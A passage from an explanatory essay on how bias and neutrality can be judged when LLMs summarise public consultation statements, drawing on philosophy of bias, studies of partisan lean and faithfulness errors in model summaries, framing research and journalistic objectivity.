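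Subbiah and colleagues used the automatic measures to draw up a "positionality portrait" for each model, a chart of which qualities its summaries raise or lower for which group. They suggest that researchers who use an LLM to interpret interviews should publish one. A portrait has an advantage over a human disclosure because it records what the summariser did with the material, not just facts that might have influenced the summary. But it covers only the qualities and groups that someone chose to measure, so a portrait by race and gender would not show whether a model summarises the views of people who oppose assisted dying less fairly.

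The study's results are also limited because many of the shifts were small, as Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge, and the models were far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The researchers suggest that larger models may not solve the problem, partly because the 3-billion-parameter model's summaries contained the fewest stereotypes. This is little more than a guess, since the study had only three models and eight rated interviews.

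### The open letter against generative AI

In December 2025, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries published an open letter, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, whose five named authors include Braun and Clarke. They argue that reflexive analysis requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", which an AI system can't be, and they also object on social and environmental justice grounds. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) go further and call generative AI methodologically invalid for qualitative research in general.

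James Goh, who runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, replied in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (2026). He cites a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions in which an AI system agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. As one of his readers complained, this misses the signatories' point, because they do not accept agreement as the test of a good analysis. Goh makes a better case with a disagreement from the same study. The human analysts had dismissed a pupil's personal anecdote, but the system counted it as evidence for an argument, which made the analysts reconsider what they meant by reasoning. An AI system can be useful in this way even if it understands nothing, provided that a person does the reconsidering.

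Academic replies mostly defend a similar division of labour. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the signatories' concerns but distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis and thinks the debate should be about who has authority over the interpretation. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, want researchers to engage critically with the technology instead of rejecting it. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object that generative AI is not a single method, since many models are open and researchers can configure them for their own purposes.

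The letter concerns reflexive research, so its objection does not cover a government using an LLM to count how many people mentioned palliative care. But consultation summaries usually go beyond counting. When an LLM puts a worry about disabled people under "safeguards", it is doing the kind of work that reflexive researchers think a person should take responsibility for and be able to explain. In Greenhalgh's terms, it matters whether an official examined that classification or just accepted it.

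### When readers agree and when they don't

The shared themes are evidence that a summary is more than one person's opinion of the material. If six careful readers all notice that some contributors fear pressure on disabled people, a seventh who leaves this out has to give a good reason, such as lack of space, and can't just say that every reading is subjective.

Agreement doesn't establish neutrality, however, because readers can all miss the same thing. If ten summarisers all counted group B as plain supporters of assisted dying and never mentioned palliative care, the five people in group B would still have good grounds for complaint. Using three LLMs instead of one helps only a little if they were trained on much the same text.

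Disagreement between summaries doesn't establish bias either. People often change their own selections, so two summaries may differ only because they were written on different days. A summariser who leaves out group C on one occasion and group D on the next is unreliable, while one who leaves out group D every time has a slant. Telling these apart requires repeated summaries of the same statements. These are much easier to get from an LLM, which can produce fifty without fatigue or any memory of its earlier attempts.

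An appeal to careful readers helps least with packaging. An official could reasonably tell group D that any competent summary with enough room would mention its worry. The official could not defend counting group B's five members as supporters in the same way, because careful readers might well have counted them differently.

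## What is a biased summary biased against?

The five people in group B can call a summary biased for allocating space by headcount, and the 60 in group A can call it biased for allocating space any other way, because the two groups are comparing it with different standards. Philosophers who study bias have tried to say what such a comparison involves, and researchers who test language models for political lean have to choose a standard to compare the models' summaries with.

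### Departing from a norm

The word "bias" comes from lawn bowling. In an excerpt from *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly explains that makers of the balls weighted one side, usually with lead, so that a ball rolled in a curve. This weighting was called the bias. Kelly keeps the idea of a proper path in his own account, arguing that bias is typically a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness.

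"Systematic" rules out random slips. The norm must also be genuine, not just a custom. If summarisers usually list supporters first, one who lists opponents first departs from the custom, but nobody has shown that the custom is right.

This account explains why people so often accuse each other of bias. Johnson (2024) argues in *Varieties of Bias* that people who accuse someone of bias are communicating that the person has not kept to what they see as the correct standard. Someone who thinks views should get space in proportion to how many people hold them will see bias in a summary that gives each reason equal space, and someone who thinks each reason deserves a hearing will see it in a headcount. People also use their own norms to check their own work, so they tend to find nothing wrong. Kelly uses this to explain the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think themselves less biased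 than others. A summariser who honestly finds no bias in their own summary therefore gives contributors little reassurance.

Some systematic departures from a norm don't look like bias. Johnson gives the example of always mispronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle". Similarly, an LLM that misspelled "palliative" in every summary would break a norm without favouring anybody. Kelly defends his account by saying that he is sharpening the everyday concept, so his version may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. He also thinks that typical biases involve treating like cases differently, which is the idea behind tests that swap the two sides. The misspelling doesn't do that, so for summaries it seems reasonable to call a departure biased only if it helps some contributors at the expense of others.

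### Criticism or description

Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "biased", for departures that deserve criticism, from a non-pejorative sense that covers coins and dice, which nobody blames for being biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that this distinction fails in the two places where Kelly relies on it, one of which is his defence against counterexamples. Berker is also suspicious of the idea that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

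This dispute affects how to read an analyst's report that an LLM's summaries are "biased towards long statements", meaning that people who write more get more space. If Berker is right, the analyst has either criticised the model or misused the word, but on Kelly's view the analyst may only have described a pattern. Someone would still have to show that the pattern is a fault, and it might not be one, since people who write at length may have more to say. Most readers will probably hear a criticism whichever philosopher is right, so it would be safer for the analyst to state the pattern and then argue that it is wrong.

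Danks and London (2017) complain in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that the same ambiguity has hampered debates about algorithms. Their taxonomy starts from a neutral definition of bias as any "deviation from a standard". An estimate is statistically biased if it deviates from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population. A judgement is morally biased if it deviates from a moral norm, and there are also legal, social and psychological biases.

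A writer who tries to avoid one of these biases can introduce another. Giving group D a quarter of the space is a statistical bias, since the group has only a tenth of the contributors. Someone might defend this on moral grounds, arguing that a summary should give the most room to the people a law could harm. For that person, cutting group D back to a tenth would remove the statistical bias but introduce a moral one.

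Choosing a standard for bias is easier in science. Hudson, a philosopher of science, calls reasoning biased if it is influenced by factors that make its conclusion less likely to be true. A summary of value statements can be wrong about some facts, such as how many people gave each reason. But how many words "taking life is wrong" deserves is not a fact of that kind, so a definition based on truth covers only some of contributors' complaints.

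### The bias paradox

Anyone who argues that no summary can be neutral will find it hard to explain what is wrong with a particular partial summary, since on that view all summaries are partial.

In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) calls the general form of this problem the bias paradox and describes how it arose in feminist philosophy. From the 1980s, feminist scholars showed that male dominance had distorted research in history, economics, biology and other fields. Feminist critics also argued that all human knowledge is partial, because everyone knows the world from a limited position, and that an impartial "view from nowhere" is unachievable. This seemed to undermine the charge of distortion, because calling male scholarship distorted appears to require the impartial standard that the critics had rejected.

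Antony responds by denying that bias is bad in itself. Any finite body of evidence fits many hypotheses, so nobody could learn anything without already favouring some of them. Children master the grammar of their language by about the age of four from a limited sample of speech. Noam Chomsky explained this by saying that they are born disposed to consider only certain grammars. For Antony, a bias is bad when it operates in the wrong context. A stage magician can use a biased coin to entertain an audience, but using the same coin for a bet cheats people who believe it is fair.

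This works well for some complaints about summaries. Readers expect a campaign group's summary to favour the campaign, but the same selection in a parliament's official analysis would abuse their trust. Similarly, an LLM that treats the opening sentence of each statement as its main point will be right about people who lead with their reasons but wrong about those who begin by conceding something to the other side, and anyone can check this by asking the writers what they meant. A preference for common reasons over rare ones is harder to assess. When Antony defends biases that help people learn about the world, her examples come from vision, language and science, where there are facts to discover, but there may be no fact about how much space group B should get. She also defends partiality towards people such as family and friends, because people need close attention from specific others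 to flourish, but a summariser usually has no such tie to the contributors.

Johnson defends a similar account, on which a bias is whatever leads us to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For instance, the visual system assumes that light comes from above, which is usually true on land but might mislead a creature near a glowing sea floor. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* that this is not the best way to understand many typical biases. For example, an official who deletes group D's point because it would embarrass the minister is biased, even though the evidence left no doubt about what group D had said.

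Rolin proposes another solution in *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2006), which responds to the philosopher Sandra Harding. Harding holds that all scientific knowledge is socially situated, and also that people in unprivileged positions are likely to have "less partial and less distorted" perspectives. To call one perspective less partial than another, she seems to need the impartial standard that her claim about situated knowledge puts in doubt. Rolin answers with contextualism about justification, the view that people justify a claim against background assumptions that nobody in their setting has given a reason to doubt. If so, they can criticise a distortion without first finding an impartial standard.

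Rolin adds that contextualism turns Harding's claim about unprivileged positions into a hypothesis that researchers can test. Some claims of this type are uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of car mechanics, who are better placed than car owners to know what is wrong with a car. Disabled people might likewise be quicker than others to notice that a summary had garbled group D's point. Researchers could test this by showing accurate and garbled summaries to disabled and non-disabled readers and seeing who spots the difference.

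Contextualism describes fairly well how people argue about summaries. Everyone can check that 60 contributors mentioned control over their own death, so a summary that reports 40 is wrong by a standard that all four groups accept. If group B then challenges headcount as a rule for allocating space, the summariser can no longer take the rule for granted and has to defend it, perhaps by citing what the officials said the consultation was for. But the contributors may not agree on the purpose of the consultation either. If they don't, contextualism explains why the dispute continues but doesn't give anyone a way to settle it.

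### Six standards for one summary

People who call a summary biased usually have one of about six standards in mind. Each can be applied to the summary of the assisted dying statements that begins "Contributors favour assisted dying by almost two to one" and introduces the opponents with "Only a minority objects".

| Standard | Verdict on the summary |
|---|---|
| What the contributors meant | Close to unbiased, but softens group D's point |
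| The spread of views among contributors | Correct in its counts; biased against group A in its use of space |
| The spread of views in the population | Unknown without a survey |
| Equal treatment of the two sides | Biased against opponents |
| What an expert would write | Depends on the expert |
| The effect on readers | Probably biased against opponents, though only a test could show it |

The summary does well when judged by what contributors meant, because it includes all four reasons. Its one lapse is the phrase "worry about pressure on disabled and old people", which presents ten people's prediction of such pressure as a feeling.

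The counts match the spread of views among contributors. But group A gets less than its proportional share of the words, so by this standard the summary is biased against group A, even though it seems to help them.

Judging a summary against the views of the population requires evidence from outside the consultation. If a good poll showed that half the country supported assisted dying, the figure of 65 in 100 would be too high as a guide to public opinion, and if the poll showed 80% support, it would be too low. The summariser could reply that the summary describes only "contributors". That is a fair defence unless readers are likely to treat the contributors as a sample of the public, as the campaign group FATE did with the Scottish survey.

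The summary does worst on equal treatment. It mentions supporters first, points out that no other reason drew even half as many people as theirs, and then says that "only" a minority objects. This is accurate, since 35 out of 100 is a minority, but "only" makes the objectors sound less important, and the summary has no similar wording about the supporters.

If the standard for neutrality is what an expert would write, someone still has to choose the expert. A pollster might well open with the 65 to 35 split, while a palliative care doctor would probably give group B's condition more prominence. Researchers who compare models with experts also need a way to score both. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) scored news summaries for emotional wording, with lower scores counting as more neutral. The source articles scored 3.78, summaries by NeutraSum, a model trained to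 write neutrally, scored 2.88, and expert-written summaries scored 2.34. The experts scored best, but on how unemotional their wording was rather than on how closely the summaries matched what an expert would write.

The effect on readers could mean the effect on their beliefs about the contributors or on their own opinions of assisted dying. A minister who finished the summary thinking that the contributors had nearly settled the question would have a false belief about them. If a summary must not change readers' own opinions, even a correct count might fail, because some people move towards what they hear is the majority view. A summary that hid the numbers might do better by this standard but worse by several of the others.

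### Two tests of news summaries

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights in the United States. They had four LLMs summarise each article three times, once from a pro-Democratic angle, once from a pro-Republican angle and once with no angle specified. They then trained one classifier to tell the default summaries from the Democratic ones and another to tell them from the Republican ones. A classifier that can only guess is right 50% of the time, so higher accuracy means that two sets of summaries are easier to tell apart. Their index is the difference:

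```
P = accuracy (Democratic vs default) − accuracy (Republican vs default)
```

If the classifiers are right 60% and 64% of the time, for example, P is −4 percentage points, which means the default summaries are closer to the Democratic ones. The average over all models and topics was −2.83 points. Eighteen of the 20 combinations of model and topic were negative, ranging from −0.53 to −9.49 for Google's PaLM 2 on guns. One model, Vicuna-7B, averaged almost exactly zero.

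The standard here is the midpoint between a model's own two partisan versions. If a model wrote a cruder imitation of a Republican, its default summaries would be easier to distinguish from the Republican ones, and P would fall even if the default summaries stayed the same. The index also doesn't use the articles. A faithful summary of an article that favours gun control should resemble the Democratic version, so some of the measured lean may have come from the articles rather than the models. The results show that the default summaries were usually a little closer to one partisan version than to the other, but not that the models distorted what they read. The models are also small or old by the standards of 2026.

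In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) grouped 742 articles into 181 news events, each covered by left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets according to AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias. In one test, they gave 13 open models equal numbers of articles from each kind of outlet and used a classifier to estimate the political leanings of the summaries. They expected an unbiased model to produce equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing summaries.

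None did. The centre's share ranged from 4% to 22%, and ten of the 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content. Vijay and colleagues found the opposite lean. The studies used different models and articles, so both results may be correct, but someone who read only one study's headline would get a misleading idea of how language models lean in general.

Expecting a summary to be one third left, one third centre and one third right assumes that the centre is a separate side that deserves equal space. That is debatable, because a centrist article may mostly report what the left and right said. The summaries from one model, Qwen2.5 7B, were 44% left, 8% centre and 48% right. About a quarter of that content would have to change category to reach equal thirds. If the ideal were half left and half right, only about 8% would have to change, and the model would look nearly balanced.

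Huang and colleagues also scored the models on all 181 events using five measures of fairness. One is the gap between the leanings with the largest and smallest shares of a summary, which is zero if all three leanings get equal space. Another is the distance between the mix of leanings in the summary and the mix in the articles, which is zero if the summary is proportional to its sources. The table shows four of the models, and lower is better in both columns.

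| Model | Gap between leanings | Distance from the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.481 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.496 | 0.589 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.586 | 0.409 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.613 | 0.420 |

Of the 13 models, the two with the smallest gaps, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 72B, were the furthest from the articles. Gemma-3 4B was the closest to the articles, and Llama-3 70B had the largest gap. Huang and colleagues see this trade-off as inherent, because a summary can't be both equal and proportional when its sources are unequal.

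The difference between equal and proportional shares can't fully explain the reversal, because 75 of the events had exactly three articles, one from each kind of outlet, and for those events the two are the same. The two measures also work differently. For the gap, the classifier labels each sentence, while for the distance it reads the whole summary and its confidence in each label counts as that leaning's share. Some of the reversal may therefore come from the measuring method. Computing both measures from the same sentence labels would show how much. If the reversal remained, an official choosing between Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 4B would have to decide whether the summaries should give each side equal space or reflect the balance of the sources.

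## Which faults in a summary can be checked against the source?

A fidelity error is a fault that anyone can demonstrate by comparing the summary with the source. A wrong count is a fidelity error, whether an official wants equal or proportional space for each side. Whether to mention supporters or opponents first is a framing choice, and careful readers of the same source can disagree about it without being wrong.

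To tell the two apart, a checker can ask whether a sentence in the summary must be true, given what the contributors wrote. If it must, the source entails the sentence. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, use entailment to define these classes, shown here with sentences about the assisted dying statements:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source entails the sentence | "More than half want people to control their own death." |
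| Contradicting | The source entails that the sentence is false | "Most contributors oppose assisted dying." |
| Fabricated | Neither of these, and outside knowledge does not establish the sentence either | "Several contributors are doctors." |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | The source entails the sentence only together with outside facts | "Sixty contributors favour a practice that Oregon allows." |
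| Ambiguous | Different readings put the sentence in different classes | "Five want good palliative care across the country first." |

The sentence about Oregon is true, but it gives supporters a precedent none of them mentioned, so it is still an addition in a report of people's views.

Group B's own wording makes the last example ambiguous. "Only if palliative care comes first" could mean that the government must provide good care everywhere before it changes the law, or that each patient must try palliative care before asking to die. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) recommends setting such cases aside before judging whether a summary is faithful, so that nobody is penalised for a reasonable reading. A summariser who picks one meaning has interpreted the statement, which is unavoidable if the wording has to change. Claiming that group B wants no conditions would distort the statement,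 because both readings include one.

### Fidelity errors in the assisted dying example

| Error | Faulty sentence | What contributors said |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | "Some fear that doctors would resign." | Nobody mentioned this |
| Reversed stance | "Ten say the law would protect disabled and old people." | Ten say it would expose them to pressure |
| Wrong attribution | "Some supporters warn of pressure on disabled people." | Only opponents raised this |
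| Wrong count | "Forty say taking life is wrong." | 25 say so |
| Dropped condition | "Another five also favour assisted dying." | The five favour it only if palliative care comes first |
| Overgeneralisation | "Contributors want people to control their own death." | 60 of the 100 gave this reason |

Dropping a condition is easy to confuse with a framing choice. The summary that gave the split as 65 to 35 counted group B's five conditional supporters as supporters, but it also described what they wanted, so a reader could recalculate the split. Without that description, the summary would present them as unconditional supporters.

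Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, add an error type called viewpoint distortion, where a summary presents something a speaker said as a fact. They consider it subjective and acceptable when little is at stake. It is more serious with value statements. A summary that includes the sentence "Taking life is wrong" without saying who thinks so is not neutral, because it presents group C's view as fact.

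### Checking one claim at a time

Checking a summary for these errors takes three steps. The checker splits the summary into single claims, finds the source statements that bear on each claim, and decides whether those statements entail it. Take the sentence "Some 65 people support assisted dying, mostly because people should control their own death, but doctors warn that old people would face pressure". It contains at least four claims:

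| Claim | Relevant statements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 65 people support assisted dying | Groups A and B | True of 60; drops the condition of the other five |
| Most supporters give control as their reason | Groups A and B | Supported, since 60 of the 65 do |
| Some contributors warn of pressure on old people | Group D | Supported |
| The people who warn of this are doctors | Group D | Fabricated, since nobody stated a profession |

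Finding the relevant statements is harder in a real consultation, because people write about several things at once. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026), in *The GDN-CC Dataset*, had five political science specialists divide 1,231 contributions to a French national consultation into 2,285 single-topic units. LLMs then restated each unit so that it made sense on its own, and the specialists corrected the results. This makes matching easier, but a restatement can contain an error. If it drops "only if palliative care comes first", a summary that also drops the condition will pass a check against the restatement, so the checker should also consult the original text.

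Some claims can be checked only against the whole source. The claim that ten out of 100 people mentioned pressure is correct only if the other 90 did not, and a checker who reads only the ten best matches would miss any others.

Splitting the summary is worth the effort because people who judge it as a whole tend to let small errors pass. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. In principle, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but the labels generally followed the average quality of the sentences at least as closely as this rule. In 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had approved, depending on the collection, five LLMs all flagged the same sentence as unfaithful. A reviewer examined 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

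LLMs can also check summaries, with mixed results. In tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages caught 72% of unfaithful sentences, but a quarter of the sentences it flagged were faithful. Ramnath and colleagues found GPT-5 fairly good at detecting opinions stated as facts but poor at detecting when a changed word had altered a speaker's meaning. Its accuracy on that second error was 55% for whole summaries, compared with 50% for guessing. Both studies used models that are now at least a year old.

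### How often summaries contain errors

Error rates vary widely with the model and with what researchers count. Ding and colleagues classified 2,044 sentences from summaries of short documents and found about 15% unfaithful. The rate was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Another 9% of sentences depended on outside knowledge. Rates are higher when researchers count whole summaries, because a single bad sentence makes a summary count as faulty. Ramnath and colleagues found at least one invented or altered detail in 70% of the 192 conversation summaries they examined, all written by Llama 3.3 70B.

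Overgeneralisation is harder to spot because the sentence often stays close to the original. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three changes: leaving out the quantity or the group studied, moving a result from the past to the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One source text reported that fixed weekly doses of a diabetes drug improved young patients' blood sugar over 26 weeks, but Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

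Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had a broad conclusion more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the instructions. Claude models did best, with differences from −1 to 20 points. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it helped with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles.

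Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text, without asking whether its own conclusions were justified. This makes their test checkable but strict, since some readers would see a change from "lowered" to "lowers" as a matter of style. The same three changes can do more damage in a summary of a consultation, where "sixty contributors want" becomes "contributors want", "respondents supported the bill" becomes "Scots support it", and "ten warned of pressure" becomes "the law needs safeguards". A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, found that LLMs rated scientific conclusions, including ones without quantities, higher than laypeople and experts did. If models find conclusions without quantities more credible than people do, that might help explain why they write so many.

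Newer models still overstate the evidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested seven systems that search for documents and write reports on them. One LLM searched for evidence supporting each main conclusion, another for evidence that limited or contradicted it, and a judge model scored how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence. Across four sets of questions, the judge found material overstatement in 25% to 27% of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research. These figures may be too high, because a human rater who scored a sample agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement.

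The systems had often not opened the pages they cited. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 the full documents and told it to match its conclusions to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. Either measure alone helped much less. An official who wants an LLM to summarise a consultation should therefore make sure it reads the full responses, not just extracts from a search.

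People still seem to write better summaries than LLMs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found this in a comparison with five leading models, and the difference grew when the researchers used newly written human summaries, which no model could have seen in training. But none of these studies measured errors in summaries of value statements from a consultation, so their error rates are only a rough guide to those in a summary a minister would receive.

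### Choices that pass every check

A summary can pass a claim-by-claim check and still steer its readers. "Ten people warn of pressure" and "ten people claim there would be pressure" report the same statements, but "claim" invites doubt. The summariser also chooses which theme label to give the ten people and where to put them in the summary, and neither choice changes the counts or reasons.

Changing a sentence from passive to active voice for style can add a claim that the source didn't make. Group D said that disabled and old people "would be pressured", without saying who would do it. Making that verb active requires a subject, and "relatives would pressure disabled and old people" blames people whom group D never mentioned. "Would face pressure" avoids the problem because it is active but doesn't say who applies the pressure.

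Psychologists have measured how much such wording can affect people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 people chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

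Many psychologists have treated the reversal as a mistake by the participants, since 200 saved out of 600 is the same outcome as 400 dead. Sher and McKenzie replied in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still carry different information, because listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice between them. In one of their experiments, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. When asked for a half-empty cup, they were more likely to pick the one that had started full than when asked for a half-full cup. A listener could therefore infer something about the earlier water level from the description. The argument applies most directly to descriptions of a single quantity, like the water in a cup, and less directly to choices between gambles.

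A minister who reads "35 contributors oppose assisted dying" might reasonably infer that the summariser had expected fewer. If the summariser had no expectation, that inference is wrong even though the sentence is true. Giving both figures, 65 and 35, partly reduces this problem, though one still has to come first.

### Taking out the moral language

Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) argue in *News is More than a Collection of Facts* that replacing strong words with mild ones to make a summary neutral changes the content. Their example is an article that quotes NGOs' harsh attack on a US climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but loses the force of the condemnation, which the journalist had chosen to report.

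One study compared five ways of asking an LLM for a summary, using 60 news articles in which annotators had marked the morally charged words. One method only asked for a summary, and another also asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing. The other three gave the model a list of charged words to keep, which came from the model itself, from the human annotators or from a smaller model trained on their annotations. Eight media experts rated how well the summaries preserved the framing, from 1 to 5. The plain request scored 2.83, the request to preserve the framing 3.46, and the list from the trained model 3.96. Ratings from members of the public improved less, from 3.15 with the plain request to 3.40 with the trained model's list. Automatic measures of summary quality hardly changed.

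Instructing the model to identify the charged words itself had a side effect. Almost a quarter of the experts' comments on the resulting summaries said it had added moral language to neutral passages, which can make a view sound stronger than its holder put it.

A summary of the assisted dying statements can understate or overstate their moral strength. "Twenty-five people have ethical reservations" reduces the judgement that taking life is wrong to mild unease, while "25 people condemn assisted dying as murder" uses a word that nobody in the example chose. A checker can compare either sentence with the statements, so a change in moral strength is often closer to a fidelity error than a matter of taste. The understatement is easier to miss because readers tend to associate calm wording with fairness.

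### Omissions, implications and loaded descriptions

Checking each claim in a summary against the source can't reveal what the summary leaves out. To find omissions, a checker would have to look for each source statement in the summary. Ramnath and colleagues tried this and describe omission as a grey area, because what a summary must include depends on its user. In their tests, 30% of summaries omitted at least one whole turn of the conversation. And 73% left out some detail, but that is hardly evidence of a problem, since summaries are meant to leave out details.

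An omission is clearly an error when it makes one of the remaining sentences false. If a summary leaves out group D and then says that all opponents think taking life is wrong, a checker can show that the sentence is false. If it says only that 25 people hold this view, every sentence is still true, and any dispute is about what to include. But limited space alone does not excuse a repeated pattern, such as the under-representation of minority views that *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found.

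A summary can also mislead by implication. "Some contributors favour assisted dying" is true when 60 of 100 do, but most readers would take it to mean fewer than half. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of meaning implicature. Listeners assume that a speaker who could easily have said "most" would have said it. Similarly, "Contributors warned of pressure on disabled people, and 35 opposed the law" suggests that the warning explains the opposition, even though 25 of the 35 had a different reason.

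*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes checking whether a summary implies consensus when opinions are split, and separately checking whether the source supports each claim. A current model can have the right information and still write answers that obscure it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), Zyskind gave LLMs 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Building a fixed answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the cited papers raised that figure to 95%. Even a more capable summariser might similarly obscure the disagreement in a divided consultation.

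A summary's implications can still be tested. Someone could show readers only the summary, ask them how many contributors favour assisted dying, and compare their answers with the real number. If most say 30 and the real number is different, the summary has misled them even though each sentence is true.

Words that both describe an action and judge it are harder to check. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick", and cruelty and courage are examples. "Pressure" in group D's statement is much like them. A daughter who mentions the cost of a care home to her father may be giving him information or pressuring him, and a reader can't decide which without a view about how she ought to behave.

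Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a word like "pressure" can be separated from the evaluation. R. M. Hare thought it could, which would let a summariser replace "pressure" with a plain description and add that group D disapproves. John McDowell doubted that someone who did not understand the evaluation could tell which new cases the word covers. If McDowell is right, a plain phrase like "discussions about the cost of care" would include conversations that group D does not object to. A summariser who writes that ten people "fear what they see as pressure" keeps the word and makes clear whose judgement it is, though "what they see as" can also sound sceptical. Using that phrase for group D's "pressure" but not for group A's "control" would treat the two sides differently.

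### Asking independent readers

A practical way to sort the hard cases is to show several people the source and the summary, and count something as a fault only if they independently agree that it is one. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*. They had two LLMs re-judge two collections of news summaries that people had labelled as faithful or not. The original labels and both models agreed on 83% of the summaries in the first collection and 85% in the second. Two people then separately reviewed 141 of the disputed cases, and agreed with each other on 88% of those from the first collection and 83% of those from the second.

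Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, because the final verdict in most of these cases was that the summary contained an error. If both reviewers reported errors at about the rate in the final verdicts, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.57 in both collections. The reviewers could also see the models' explanations and the words the models had marked, so they may have agreed partly because the same explanation persuaded them both.

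How well people agree about a fault seems to depend on the kind of fault. Two people who rated 73 conclusions for Singha Roy and colleagues gave the same score out of five 58% of the time, and their kappa on whether an overstatement was material was 0.62. Trained readers of the life stories reached only 0.44 when they judged accuracy, warmth and stereotyping. The comparison is loose because the studies used different materials and scales, but people probably agree less about tone than about a wrong number.

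The criterion can fail when readers all miss a real error, as the people who approved faulty summaries did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It can also fail when readers who share an opinion all object to a sentence only because they dislike it. Ten supporters of assisted dying might agree that "warn" is unfair to their side, while ten opponents might see nothing wrong with it.

Checking works better if readers judge one claim at a time, mark the words they object to, and point to the statements that conflict with them. A reader who objects to "forty say taking life is wrong" can point to the 25 statements that say so and the 75 that don't. A reader who objects to "only a minority objects" can explain why "only" is unfair, but can't find a statement that makes the sentence false. By this test, the five people in group B could insist that any summary listing them as supporters also mention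 palliative care, but not that it count them with the opponents.

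## What have journalists and Wikipedia editors learned about neutrality?

Like someone summarising a consultation, journalists and Wikipedia editors have to decide which views count as sides of a dispute and how to word them, for example whether to write "warn" or "claim". Unlike the summariser, they also choose whom to quote. They make these decisions every day, usually with partisans on both sides ready to complain, and have argued for decades about the rules they use.

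### Objectivity as a method and as a stance

American newspapers have not always tried to be neutral. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes research by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who found that in 1870 almost 90% of urban dailies that covered politics advertised their link to a party. Neutral reporting spread in the twentieth century, as printing became cheaper and journalism became a profession.

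Journalists have used "objectivity" to mean both a method and a stance. Reporters who follow the method verify claims before printing them, attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and give anyone they accuse a chance to reply. Reporters who take the stance show no opinion. A reporter can do either without the other. For example, one who openly supports assisted dying can still phone an opponent to check a quotation.

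Most of the method carries over to summaries. Verification means checking for fidelity errors, and a right of reply might mean showing group D the sentence about its view before publishing it. The stance is easier to imitate than the method. An LLM can write in an even tone about anything, so its tone isn't evidence that it has read the statements correctly.

### The critics

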